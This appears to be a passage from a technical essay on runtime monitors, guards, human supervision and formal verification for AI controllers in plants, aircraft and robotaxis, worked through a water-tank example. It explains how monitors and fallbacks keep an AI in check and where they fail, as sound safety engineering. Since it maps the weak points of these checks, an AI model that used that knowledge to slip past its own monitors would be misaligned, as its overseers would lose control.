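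In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) address the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms by looking for the moment when the pattern of forecast errors changes. Their method has provable guarantees on both, and it shortened the delay on three real driving datasets.

A graded response can start before the evidence is conclusive. At the first abnormal result, a controller outside the AI could cap the tank's inflow at 0.10 m³/s, and after the third it could switch to the backup. The water would then reach only 4.20 m in the same three minutes. A false alarm would do little harm. If customers were drawing 0.12 m³/s, the level would fall by 6 cm for each minute under the cap.

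A system can also tighten its limits as its uncertainty grows, without waiting for an alarm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of an AI that chose cooling settings in two commercial buildings. The AI considered many possible actions and kept only those that an ensemble of models predicted would stay within the limits, after adding a margin that grew with the ensemble's uncertainty. If no action qualified, the existing controls took over.

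*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system with different thresholds for granting and withdrawing an AI's control. The AI first runs for at least five hours in shadow mode, in which the software records its commands without carrying them out. It can gain control if its predicted violation rate is below 40 percent, and it loses control if the measured rate reaches 60 percent. The gap between the thresholds discourages repeated switching. Those rates might be tolerable for room temperature but would be far too high for tank overflows. So far the AI has run only in shadow mode, on 104 cooling units, so there is no evidence of how well the rule works with the AI in control.

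### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

Aircraft researchers have combined several of these methods in one system. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a drone that steers itself along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

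The network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It did even better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. The limit for these runs was 40 feet (about 12 m) from the centreline. Another taxiing study, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), set it at 2 m. The choice of limit affects how large a network's region of competence appears.

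A separate monitor, written as conventional software, reads the aircraft's signals once a second and checks 28 rules. The table shows some of them.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., on approved runways and without thick fog |
| Training data | Stay in the part of the runway that the training images covered |
| Camera | Keep brightness and blur within limits, with no lasting obstruction |
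| Network output | The estimates must not freeze or jump around |
| Aircraft | Do not stay near the right edge while pointing further right for more than 10 seconds |
| Switching | Do not change controllers too often |

The monitor can choose between two networks. The first performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. The second is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears there. In a 2023 version, He and Schumann give an example rule for switching because of blur. The blur must last 10 seconds, and the second network must have been inactive for the previous 20 seconds. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over.

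Many of these rules don't need a statistical measure of novelty. The time limit works because the researchers had already found the afternoon failure in the simulator, so it would not help if a new hangar cast a shadow on the runway at 11 a.m.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a different monitor for the same task, which Collins Aerospace demonstrated on Boeing's automatic taxiing system. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, image processing and motion sensors, and the software uses whichever estimate is most certain. It predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

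The team tested the design with a deliberately poor network trained only on morning images. In a test at 4 p.m., the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. The system uses the result to decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary slow or halt, while the aircraft's position determines whether it has to stop. This is a sensible use of a fallible detector because a false alarm delays the recovery, and if the detector misses a real problem, the position monitors can stop the aircraft again. Neither team gives a false-alarm rate for its complete monitor.

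### Adelard's regions and recovery paths

Adelard sets out a more general architecture for nuclear plants, with three kinds of monitor. Environment monitors check the AI's inputs and surroundings, as the time and fog rules do for the drone. Health monitors check the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Behaviour monitors check its outputs for problems such as estimates that jump around. Together, the monitors must keep the AI within regions that the designers define in advance.

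| Region | Meaning | Possible values for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Operational envelope | Conditions expected in normal service | 2.5 to 4.0 m, with an outflow of 0.05 to 0.15 m³/s |
| Effective region | Conditions in which specifications and tests show that the AI works | 2.0 to 4.5 m, with an outflow of 0.03 to 0.18 m³/s |
| Safe region | Conditions in which the system remains safe | Below 5.0 m |

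The operational envelope should lie inside both other regions. If the plant leaves the envelope, how it recovers depends on where it ends up. When demand drops to 0.04 m³/s on a holiday, the tank is still in the effective region, so the AI can bring it back to normal without help. When the outlet shuts, the tank leaves the effective region but may remain safe for another 200 seconds, and a monitor has to hand over control within that time. If the water approaches the rim, the backup or the trip has to act even if the AI's inputs look normal.

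Adelard expects that a person will usually take over, because a conventional system probably cannot do the AI's job. That is reasonable for interpreting images but too pessimistic for many pumps and cooling systems. Google and ENEOS both kept conventional controls that could take over from their AI.

The report advises against relying heavily on out-of-distribution detectors. A detector built from the training data is hard to assure for many of the same reasons as the AI itself. Adelard also warns that an AI's confidence value is at best an approximation, and that nobody should treat it as a probability or base a reliability calculation on it. So even if a detector had caught 99 percent of test cases, the waterworks could not multiply its overflow risk by 0.01.

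### Wrong in familiar conditions

Adelard notes that a learned model may also contain isolated errors inside the region where tests show that it works. The tank's AI might respond correctly at 4.20 m and 4.22 m but command full inflow at 4.21 m. A domain check or a distance measure would not flag that level as unusual.

Good uncertainty estimates are not enough to detect when the AI is outside its competence, because they may be right only on average. Suppose an AI that controls the level in a tank reports 99 percent confidence in every command, and 99 percent of its commands are correct. If all the errors occur when the tank is nearly full, the reported confidence is too high just when a mistake could cause an overflow. Guo and Su point out that traffic forecasts can remain plausible while their accuracy collapses, with no rise in the reported uncertainty.

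Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check a network's answers against known geometry. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates its own uncertainty. On images similar to the training data, the estimates were close to the actual errors, though slightly too small. Software then calculates the aircraft position that best fits all four corners and measures how far the corners are from where they should appear from that position. When the researchers misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 m, no position fitted well, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. But if all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, the check can miss a wrong position because it can fit the corners perfectly.

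The training data may also predate changes to the plant. Suppose contractors have removed the tank's overflow pipe at 4.4 m since the data was collected. In the old records, full inflow at 4.3 m never caused harm, so every model in an ensemble may recommend it with confidence. The level and flows resemble those in the records, and the water rises as expected until it passes 4.4 m. The backup's trigger at 4.65 m still works because it depends only on the water level.

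## Human supervision

An operator who saw the contractors remove the tank's overflow pipe would know why full inflow at 4.3 m had become dangerous, even if every model in the ensemble still recommended it. People know things that sensors don't detect, and this is a good reason to keep them in charge of automatic equipment. Their duties at the plant determine whether they can use that knowledge in time.

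### Approving, watching and being called

A supervisor may have to approve every command before it takes effect, as the ENEOS operators did for six months. Another may watch the AI and step in when something looks wrong. A third may do other work until the system alerts them that it needs help. The table shows what each role would require at the tank.

| The person needs | To approve each command | To watch and intervene | To answer a call |
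|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed inflow, the level and both flows | A display on which a wrong command stands out | A summary of what has happened and what has already failed |
| Time | Under 10 seconds per command | Enough to stop the pump before the tank overflows | The same, plus time to catch up on events |
| Skill | Knowing what the right inflow would be | Spotting trouble early and running the tank by hand | Taking over without having followed the build-up |
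| Authority | Permission to refuse without giving a reason | Permission to stop the pump without asking a manager | Permission to change how the site runs and to send a crew |
| A working control | A reject button, and a safe default if nobody answers | A stop button wired to the pump's contactor | A link to the site that survives whatever caused the call |

Human approval suits slow decisions. The ENEOS operators used to adjust their valves about every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour shift, and a person can think properly about 32 recommendations. The tank's AI issues 2,880 commands in the same time. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that people may be able to verify an AI's output in principle, but not in a reasonable time. The regulators write that in such cases either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to deal with its failures.

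An AI may not recognise when it needs help. The tank's AI has never encountered a shut outlet, so it would command full inflow without calling anyone. A guard should call for help instead, for example whenever the outflow leaves the AI's declared range or the backup controller takes over.

### A time budget for the tank

The earlier sections assumed that an operator needs 180 seconds to respond to an alarm and stop the pump. The table shows one possible breakdown of those 180 seconds after a crew shuts the outlet.

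| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator hears the alarm and finds the right screen | 40 |
| Diagnose | The operator compares the level with the flows and realises that the outlet is shut | 70 |
| Decide | The operator chooses between stopping the pump and having the outlet reopened | 20 |
| Act | The operator opens the pump's controls, presses stop and confirms | 45 |
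| Plant response | The pump runs down over 10 seconds, delivering as much water as 5 seconds of full flow | 5 |

If the water starts at 3.0 m with the pump at full flow, the tank overflows in 200 seconds, so the operator succeeds with 20 seconds to spare. This margin assumes that the alarm sounds as soon as the outlet shuts. A detector that checks once a minute and waits for three abnormal results could take 180 seconds just to sound the alarm.

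From 4.0 m, the tank overflows in 100 seconds, while the operator is still working out what is wrong. The operator could instead follow a written rule to stop the pump when the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards. Skipping the diagnosis and the decision cuts the response to 90 seconds, which is just fast enough, but a float switch can stop the pump in a fraction of a second. Operators add most when the right response isn't obvious, but those cases also take them the longest.

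### Why designers count on so little

Nuclear designers avoid relying on quick human action. ONR's guidance for British nuclear inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), states that safety systems should start automatically after any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, so that nobody has to intervene during that time. Operators may still act sooner and start a safety system themselves, but the design should not let them cancel a correct safety action.

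The reasoning is that a reactor can fail in many ways and the cause may not be obvious. The International Atomic Energy Agency also requires designers to consider how an operator could make matters worse by misreading the situation. As an example of a cautious assumption, the agency gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Western European regulators count this time from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts it from when the operators learn that protective action is needed.

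For the tank at 3.0 m, a 30-minute allowance would limit the inflow to 40 m³ / 1,800 s, or about 0.022 m³/s, which is a ninth of the pump's capacity and far too little for the customers. ONR lets the owners of simpler plants argue that the assumption shouldn't apply to them. It also uses realistic times instead of the fixed 30 minutes for estimates of overall risk. The principles behind the rule are under review, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

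The NRC, the American regulator, considered setting criteria for safety-related operator actions but closed the issue without new requirements, because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Its guidance on manual actions during a fire calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible. Half an hour is therefore better seen as a cautious design convention than as a measured limit on what people can do.

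Process engineers usually assume that an operator responds successfully to an alarm nine times in ten. That is reasonable even for trained staff, because every step in the response has to succeed. If each of the five steps in the tank's time budget succeeds 98 percent of the time, all five succeed only about 90 percent of the time. The alarm may also fail. If it uses the AI's level gauge and the gauge has stuck at 3.0 m, the operator never hears it. A second alarm for the same operator does little good if the operator is out of the room or has misunderstood the first one.

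### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are difficult and arbitrarily grouped, and the operator gets little support for them.

The operator also gets less practice. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on studies of people moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators moved it smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Yet when a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task requires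 more skill than normal.

Knowledge of the plant fades too, and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. The tank's supervisor has at most 200 seconds to form one, whereas Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Good automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose customers draw 0.12 m³/s and a leak slowly opens downstream of the tank's outflow meter, so the meter counts the lost water as demand. The AI raises the inflow to match, and the level stays at 3.0 m for weeks. When the leak reaches 0.08 m³/s, the pump is at its maximum of 0.20 m³/s. The level begins to fall only when the leak grows further, and by then the AI cannot stop the fall. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends and to fail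 obviously.

Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. ENEOS reports four years of service without a problem caused by its AI model. Its operators together used to make about 35,000 adjustments a year. Unless the company gives them other practice, they will be less ready to run the tower by hand than they were in 2021.

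Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works at a Norwegian research institute that studies control rooms, raises the same concern about AI in nuclear plants. Bye leaves open whether people whose only experience is monitoring or reviewing will be able to step in. Much of the evidence about skill loss comes from older automation, and little long-term evidence exists about people who supervise learned controllers.

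### Attention, alarms and trust

People are poorly suited to watching for rare faults. In experiments that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War, volunteers watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Citing this work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

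Plants therefore use alarms, but too many alarms are no more useful than none. A detector that gives 14 false alarms a day at one tank would give 560 across the utility's forty tanks, or about one every two and a half minutes. At three minutes each, dealing with them would take 28 hours a day. Bye writes that floods of alarms have troubled the process industries for decades. Operators often judge the state of the plant from the pattern of alarms, and irrelevant alarms make that pattern harder to see.

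Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that operators may come to assume that an AI is always right and verify its output only as a formality. An operator who approves the tank's commands might see 999 good ones for every bad one and get into the habit of approving them all. The regulators also describe the opposite problem, in which people distrust the AI and second-guess everything it does. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and recognise when it malfunctions, but they can't do this with a neural network.

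Even conscientious checking can make a system perform worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance reduced a system's performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer gave them extra work.

More fundamentally, Bainbridge saw that if a computer controls the plant because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results are acceptable. The tank's supervisor can't recalculate the best inflow every 10 seconds, but can see that far more water has entered than left over the past hour. For closer supervision, she wrote, the computer has to use a method and pace that people can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

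Experience in aviation suggests that designers overestimate how fast people respond. In the MCAS simulator test, a Boeing pilot took far longer to respond than the design assumed. The waterworks should treat its 180-second figure with the same suspicion until it has timed how long a person takes to respond.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

One supervisor can look after many automated sites if the sites rarely need help at the same time. Waymo's driverless taxi service works this way. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests for information, and the vehicle's software can reject their advice. They do not drive the vehicles or watch them continuously.

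On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

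The company gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), and the city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to fail, with no notable trouble for Waymo's vehicles at first |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
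| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo vehicle is in its way |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless vehicles |

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't show how many vehicles were waiting for an assistant at a dark light.

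The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says that the vehicles' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo knows of two vehicles that emergency crews had to move, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

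The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the vehicles to be taken off the road.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the vehicles. That seems right, since it was reasonable for each vehicle to stop and request confirmation. The problem arose because hundreds of them were in the same power cut. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and has acknowledged that it needed to adapt them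 to the fleet's current size.

The same arithmetic applies to the waterworks. If each of the 40 tanks needs ten minutes of help a week, the work takes less than seven of the week's 168 hours, so one operator on duty can handle the average load. But suppose a burst main leads crews to shut the outlets of 20 tanks at once. Each tank will overflow in 200 seconds and takes 180 seconds to deal with, so the operator can save only one. A second operator would save one more. A single button that stops all 20 pumps would save them all, although pressing it by mistake would cut off the supply to 20 tanks.

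Waymo's main remedy resembles that button. The company can now tell all its vehicles about a regional power cut, so they can cross dark intersections without sending a request for help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that are out, so managers can act before the queue of requests gets long.

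City supervisors were not satisfied. At a March 2026 hearing, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), outsiders also have trouble comparing companies because practices vary widely and firms disclose little about them.

Extra staff might not have cleared the streets anyway. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free them in a particular order. Assistants who treat each request separately won't see that order. An operator managing 20 tanks with rising water levels could face a similar problem if draining one tank sent its water into the next.

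A fix for dark traffic lights doesn't cover other emergencies. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo vehicles could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service again. A storm, like a power cut, affects many vehicles at once. The number of supervisors should therefore depend on the worst event of this kind that the owner can foresee. The sites also need a safe way to wait when even that number is too small, because stopping can be unsafe, as it was when an ambulance needed to pass vehicles stopped in the road.

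### Giving people a job they can do

People can still be a useful safeguard. After an Airbus left Bilbao, two frozen sensors put it into a dive. No designer had written a rule for this, but the commander and technicians on the ground dealt with it. Bye expects that safety-related operations will always need people, because some design assumptions will turn out to be wrong.

The Bilbao crew had time, though, and a working control stick. Limiting the AI's authority is one way to give the tank's operator time. At full inflow, a high-level alarm would have to sound at 3.2 m to leave the operator 180 seconds. The tank normally runs at up to 4.0 m, so the alarm would sound constantly. Capping the inflow at 0.10 m³/s allows the alarm to be set at 4.1 m, above the normal range. The backup controller should close the valve at 4.65 m, 110 seconds after the alarm, so the operator is needed mainly if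 the controller fails to do so.

Reducing the number of alarms also helps. When a burst main shuts 20 outlets, the operator needs one message about the main instead of 20 about tanks. Bye suggests that AI could filter alarms to supplement the operators' own analysis. Keeping the original alarms available is sensible, since a filter could hide an important one. Bainbridge supported showing the most important readings on directly wired displays, so that operators who normally use computer screens can still see those readings when the computer fails.

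To keep manual skills alive, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. At the tank this would cost little, and the float switch could stay active throughout. Where manual running is too risky or expensive, operators need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of set responses. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that, where AI is used, training should also cover how to recognise its failures, take control from it and give control back.

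Bye suggests a "wild idea" for keeping operators alert, in which a language model could mix bad advice with good so that they have to think about all of it. Bainbridge had considered something similar and rejected it, because operators who see a computer fail too often stop trusting it. Planting errors in a simulator avoids most of this problem, as long as the operators know that the live system never plants them.

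Drills also provide the response times used in the time budget. Suppose the waterworks runs an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. and the operator takes 240 seconds to stop the pump instead of 180. With the tank at 4.0 m, the waterworks then has to lower the cap on the AI's inflow from 0.10 to about 0.083 m³/s (20 m³ / 240 s) until the operators get faster.

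## Mathematical proof of the controller and its guards

Tests of an AI controller, like drills for operators, cover only the situations somebody tried. An AI that makes an error only at a level of 4.21 m could pass thousands of tests. A mathematical proof can cover every level between 4.0 and 5.0 m. It shows that a property holds for every state and input that a model of the system allows, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out.

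Engineers can prove a property of the neural network alone, such as that it never commands more than 0.10 m³/s when the level is above 4.0 m. They can also prove a property of the network and the tank together, such as that the water never reaches the rim. Or they can prove, without considering how the network works, that a guard keeps the water below the rim whatever the network commands.

### Bounds on a two-neuron network

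Suppose a tiny network sets the tank's inflow from the level *L*, using two neurons:

*a* = max(0, *L* − 3)

*b* = max(0, *L* − 4)

inflow = 0.20 − 0.15*a* + 0.10*b*

The controller commands an inflow of 0.20 m³/s at a level of 3.0 m, 0.05 m³/s at 4.0 m and zero at the rim. The claim to prove is that the inflow is at most 0.10 m³/s at every level from 4.0 to 5.0 m.

Bound propagation passes the whole range of levels through the network in one calculation. Over this range, *a* is between 1 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1. The inflow is highest when *a* is small and *b* is large, so it can be at most 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.15. This bound is too high to prove the claim, but it doesn't disprove it, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 never occur at the same level.

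If we split the range in half, the bound is 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.10 from 4.0 to 4.5 m and 0.20 − 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.075 from 4.5 to 5.0 m. Both halves satisfy the claim, so it holds for the whole range.

A better method keeps each neuron as a formula in *L*. Above 4.0 m both neurons are active, and their formulas combine into inflow = 0.25 − 0.05*L*, which is never more than 0.05. The bound is exact because neither neuron switches on or off within this range. If one did, the software would have to either enclose its output between two straight lines, which loosens the bound, or treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, which could produce about a billion cases for thirty such neurons.

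Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, although good bounds often eliminate most cases early.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Checking a property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

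The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property, and three tools settled all of them. They proved the property for 139 and found inputs that violate it for the other 47. The table shows some of the other problems in the competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The certificate is valid in every state within set bounds |
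| Predictors of power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Small changes in demand don't push the solution far beyond the grid's limits |
| An image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to an image don't change its label |

The winning tool settled 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the same number as the largest one in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

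Parameter counts overstate what the tools can do for control. Each proof about the image classifier covers only slight variations of one picture, while a waterworks needs a proof that covers every level and flow the tank might have. The safety certificates are closer to that need, but those networks are tiny. Three tools settled all 12 certificate problems, proving six certificates valid and six invalid.

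Language models are far beyond what current tools can verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but its designers limited them to at most 76,000 parameters so that the tools might be able to verify them.

Verification tools also make mistakes. One new tool, Agate, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a late bug. Seven other tools gave 180 such answers between them, including one from the competition's winner. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

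Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The split-range proof above put the lower half's bound at exactly 0.10, the limit, so a rounding error in the calculation could decide whether the proof succeeds. The actual commands in that half never exceed 0.05, so they are safe either way. In a network whose actual maximum was 0.10, rounding could push a command slightly over the limit, so engineers should leave a margin.

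### Putting the network in a loop with the tank

The tank can overflow even if engineers have proved that the inflow never exceeds 0.10 m³/s. With the outlet shut, that flow fills the tank from a level of 4.0 m in 200 seconds. To rule out an overflow, engineers have to analyze the network and the water together, because each command changes the level and each new level changes the next command. They calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in after each step.

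An exact reachable set is usually too hard to calculate, so tools use a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set avoids the hazard, the plant is safe, but the excess can grow at every step.

Suppose the level starts somewhere between 4.0 and 4.2 m with the outlet shut, and the two-neuron network sends a command every 10 seconds. It commands 0.05 m³/s at 4.0 m, which raises the water to 4.025 m, and 0.04 m³/s at 4.2 m, which raises it to 4.22 m. The range of possible levels therefore narrows from 20 cm to 19.5 cm.

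A simple tool that records only the two ranges, levels from 4.0 to 4.2 m and inflows from 0.04 to 0.05 m³/s, doesn't record how level and inflow are related. It has to allow for the highest inflow at the highest level and the lowest inflow at the lowest level, so its range of levels widens to 20.5 cm. The error compounds with each step, and after 44 steps, a little over seven minutes, the calculated set includes an overflow, although no real run has passed 4.74 m.

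Better tools track how the variables depend on each other, or divide the starting region into small pieces. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP results that Sasaki and colleagues report, one tool split a small drone's starting region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove that the drone reaches and holds its target height. Another took 33 seconds. A third succeeded only for a starting region one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

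Four tools were tested on 12 controlled systems. No network had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The outcomes were almost the same as in 2025. In one unsolved problem, a spacecraft has to obey a speed limit while approaching another spacecraft. Simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance.

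Developers can train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, trained on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

Sometimes engineers can avoid long reachability calculations by using a barrier function, as the tank's filter does. With the outlet shut and the level above 4.0 m, the two-neuron network closes only 2.5 percent of the remaining gap to the rim in each step, within the filter's 5 percent limit. A suitable function is hard to find in a complicated plant, and the safety certificates in the competition are networks trained to do this.

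The result also depends on how the model represents time. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range when it sends a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool can model only controllers that respond continuously, and the same network failed in that model. Both results are correct for their own models. If the waterworks updated its AI's commands every 5 seconds instead of every 10, it would need a new proof, even though faster updates sound safer.

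### NASA's proof of the switch

A guard is much easier to prove correct than the AI controller, because it is simple and the proof can ignore how the AI works internally. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA gave such a proof for the Simplex design, which switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted backup. They used PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof.

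Their model repeats a cycle. If the monitor's condition holds, the untrusted controller runs for at most a time τ before the next check. If the condition fails, the backup runs. The researchers proved that the plant in any system of this form stays safe if three statements are true. The table applies these statements to the tank with its trigger at 4.65 m.

| Statement to prove | For the tank |
|---|---|
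| The plant starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can already keep the plant safe | The level starts at 3.0 m |
| Whatever the AI commands, the plant stays safe until the next check, and the backup can keep it safe if the condition then fails | A reading just below 4.65 m may mean 4.70 m, and 10 seconds of full inflow raises that to 4.80 m, below the recoverable limit of 4.90 m |
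| From there, the backup keeps the plant safe however long it runs | Closing the valve adds at most 10 cm, so the water stops by 4.90 m |

The proof needs only a limit on the AI's physical effect, which for the tank is the pump's maximum flow. The table therefore doesn't include the AI's training or design.

Trying to prove a design can reveal mistakes in it. In one of the NASA examples, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. The researchers found during the proof that it works only if

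τ ≤ (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>) / *A*

where *V*<sub>max</sub> and *V*<sub>min</sub> are the drones' highest and lowest speeds and *A* is the follower's braking rate. With speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the monitor has to check at least every 2.5 seconds.

In another example, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace. When it leaves an inner circle, the backup turns it until it faces the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring around the inner circle must be wide enough for the distance the drone covers between checks plus the full width of its turn. The inner circle also has a minimum size, because otherwise the drone's turning circle could enclose the centre and the drone would never face it. The researchers calculated the length of the turn in advance, because a backup that checked the drone's heading only at intervals could miss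 the moment to stop turning.

Handing control back to the AI requires proving a fourth statement, that the monitor's condition for the AI holds whenever the backup is allowed to stop. The tank passes if the AI regains control at 4.0 m. If a typing error set the return level to 4.7 m, the proof would fail because that level is above the trigger.

Slagel and colleagues also prove that a drone avoiding oncoming traffic can return to the condition for using the untrusted controller. This is weaker than the safety result because it shows that at least one possible run recovers, not that every run does. They say the paper does not deal with the many difficulties of industrial deployment. For example, their monitor reads the true state, so the tank version adds a 5 cm allowance for gauge error.

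### Checking that the plant still matches the model

A proof about a tank with one inlet does not cover a tank with a leaking valve. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a proved model into a check that runs while the plant operates. The check compares two successive measurements and passes only if the model allows the change between them. If the check fails, the proof may no longer apply, and a fallback takes over.

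ModelPlex works with KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that combine software with physical motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the tool to a neural network that controls a car and cites later work by Mitsch and Platzer on systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

In the tank's model, an inflow of 0.10 m³/s raises the water by at most 5 cm in 10 seconds. Because the gauge may read up to 5 cm low, the check has to accept an apparent rise of up to 10 cm. A leak of 0.02 m³/s adds only 1 cm in that time, so it can pass every 10-second check. A second check over two minutes would catch it, because the leak would add 12 cm, which is more than the 5 cm that gauge error could explain.

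The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If water is leaking through the inlet valve, sending the valve another close command won't help, but cutting the pump's power will.

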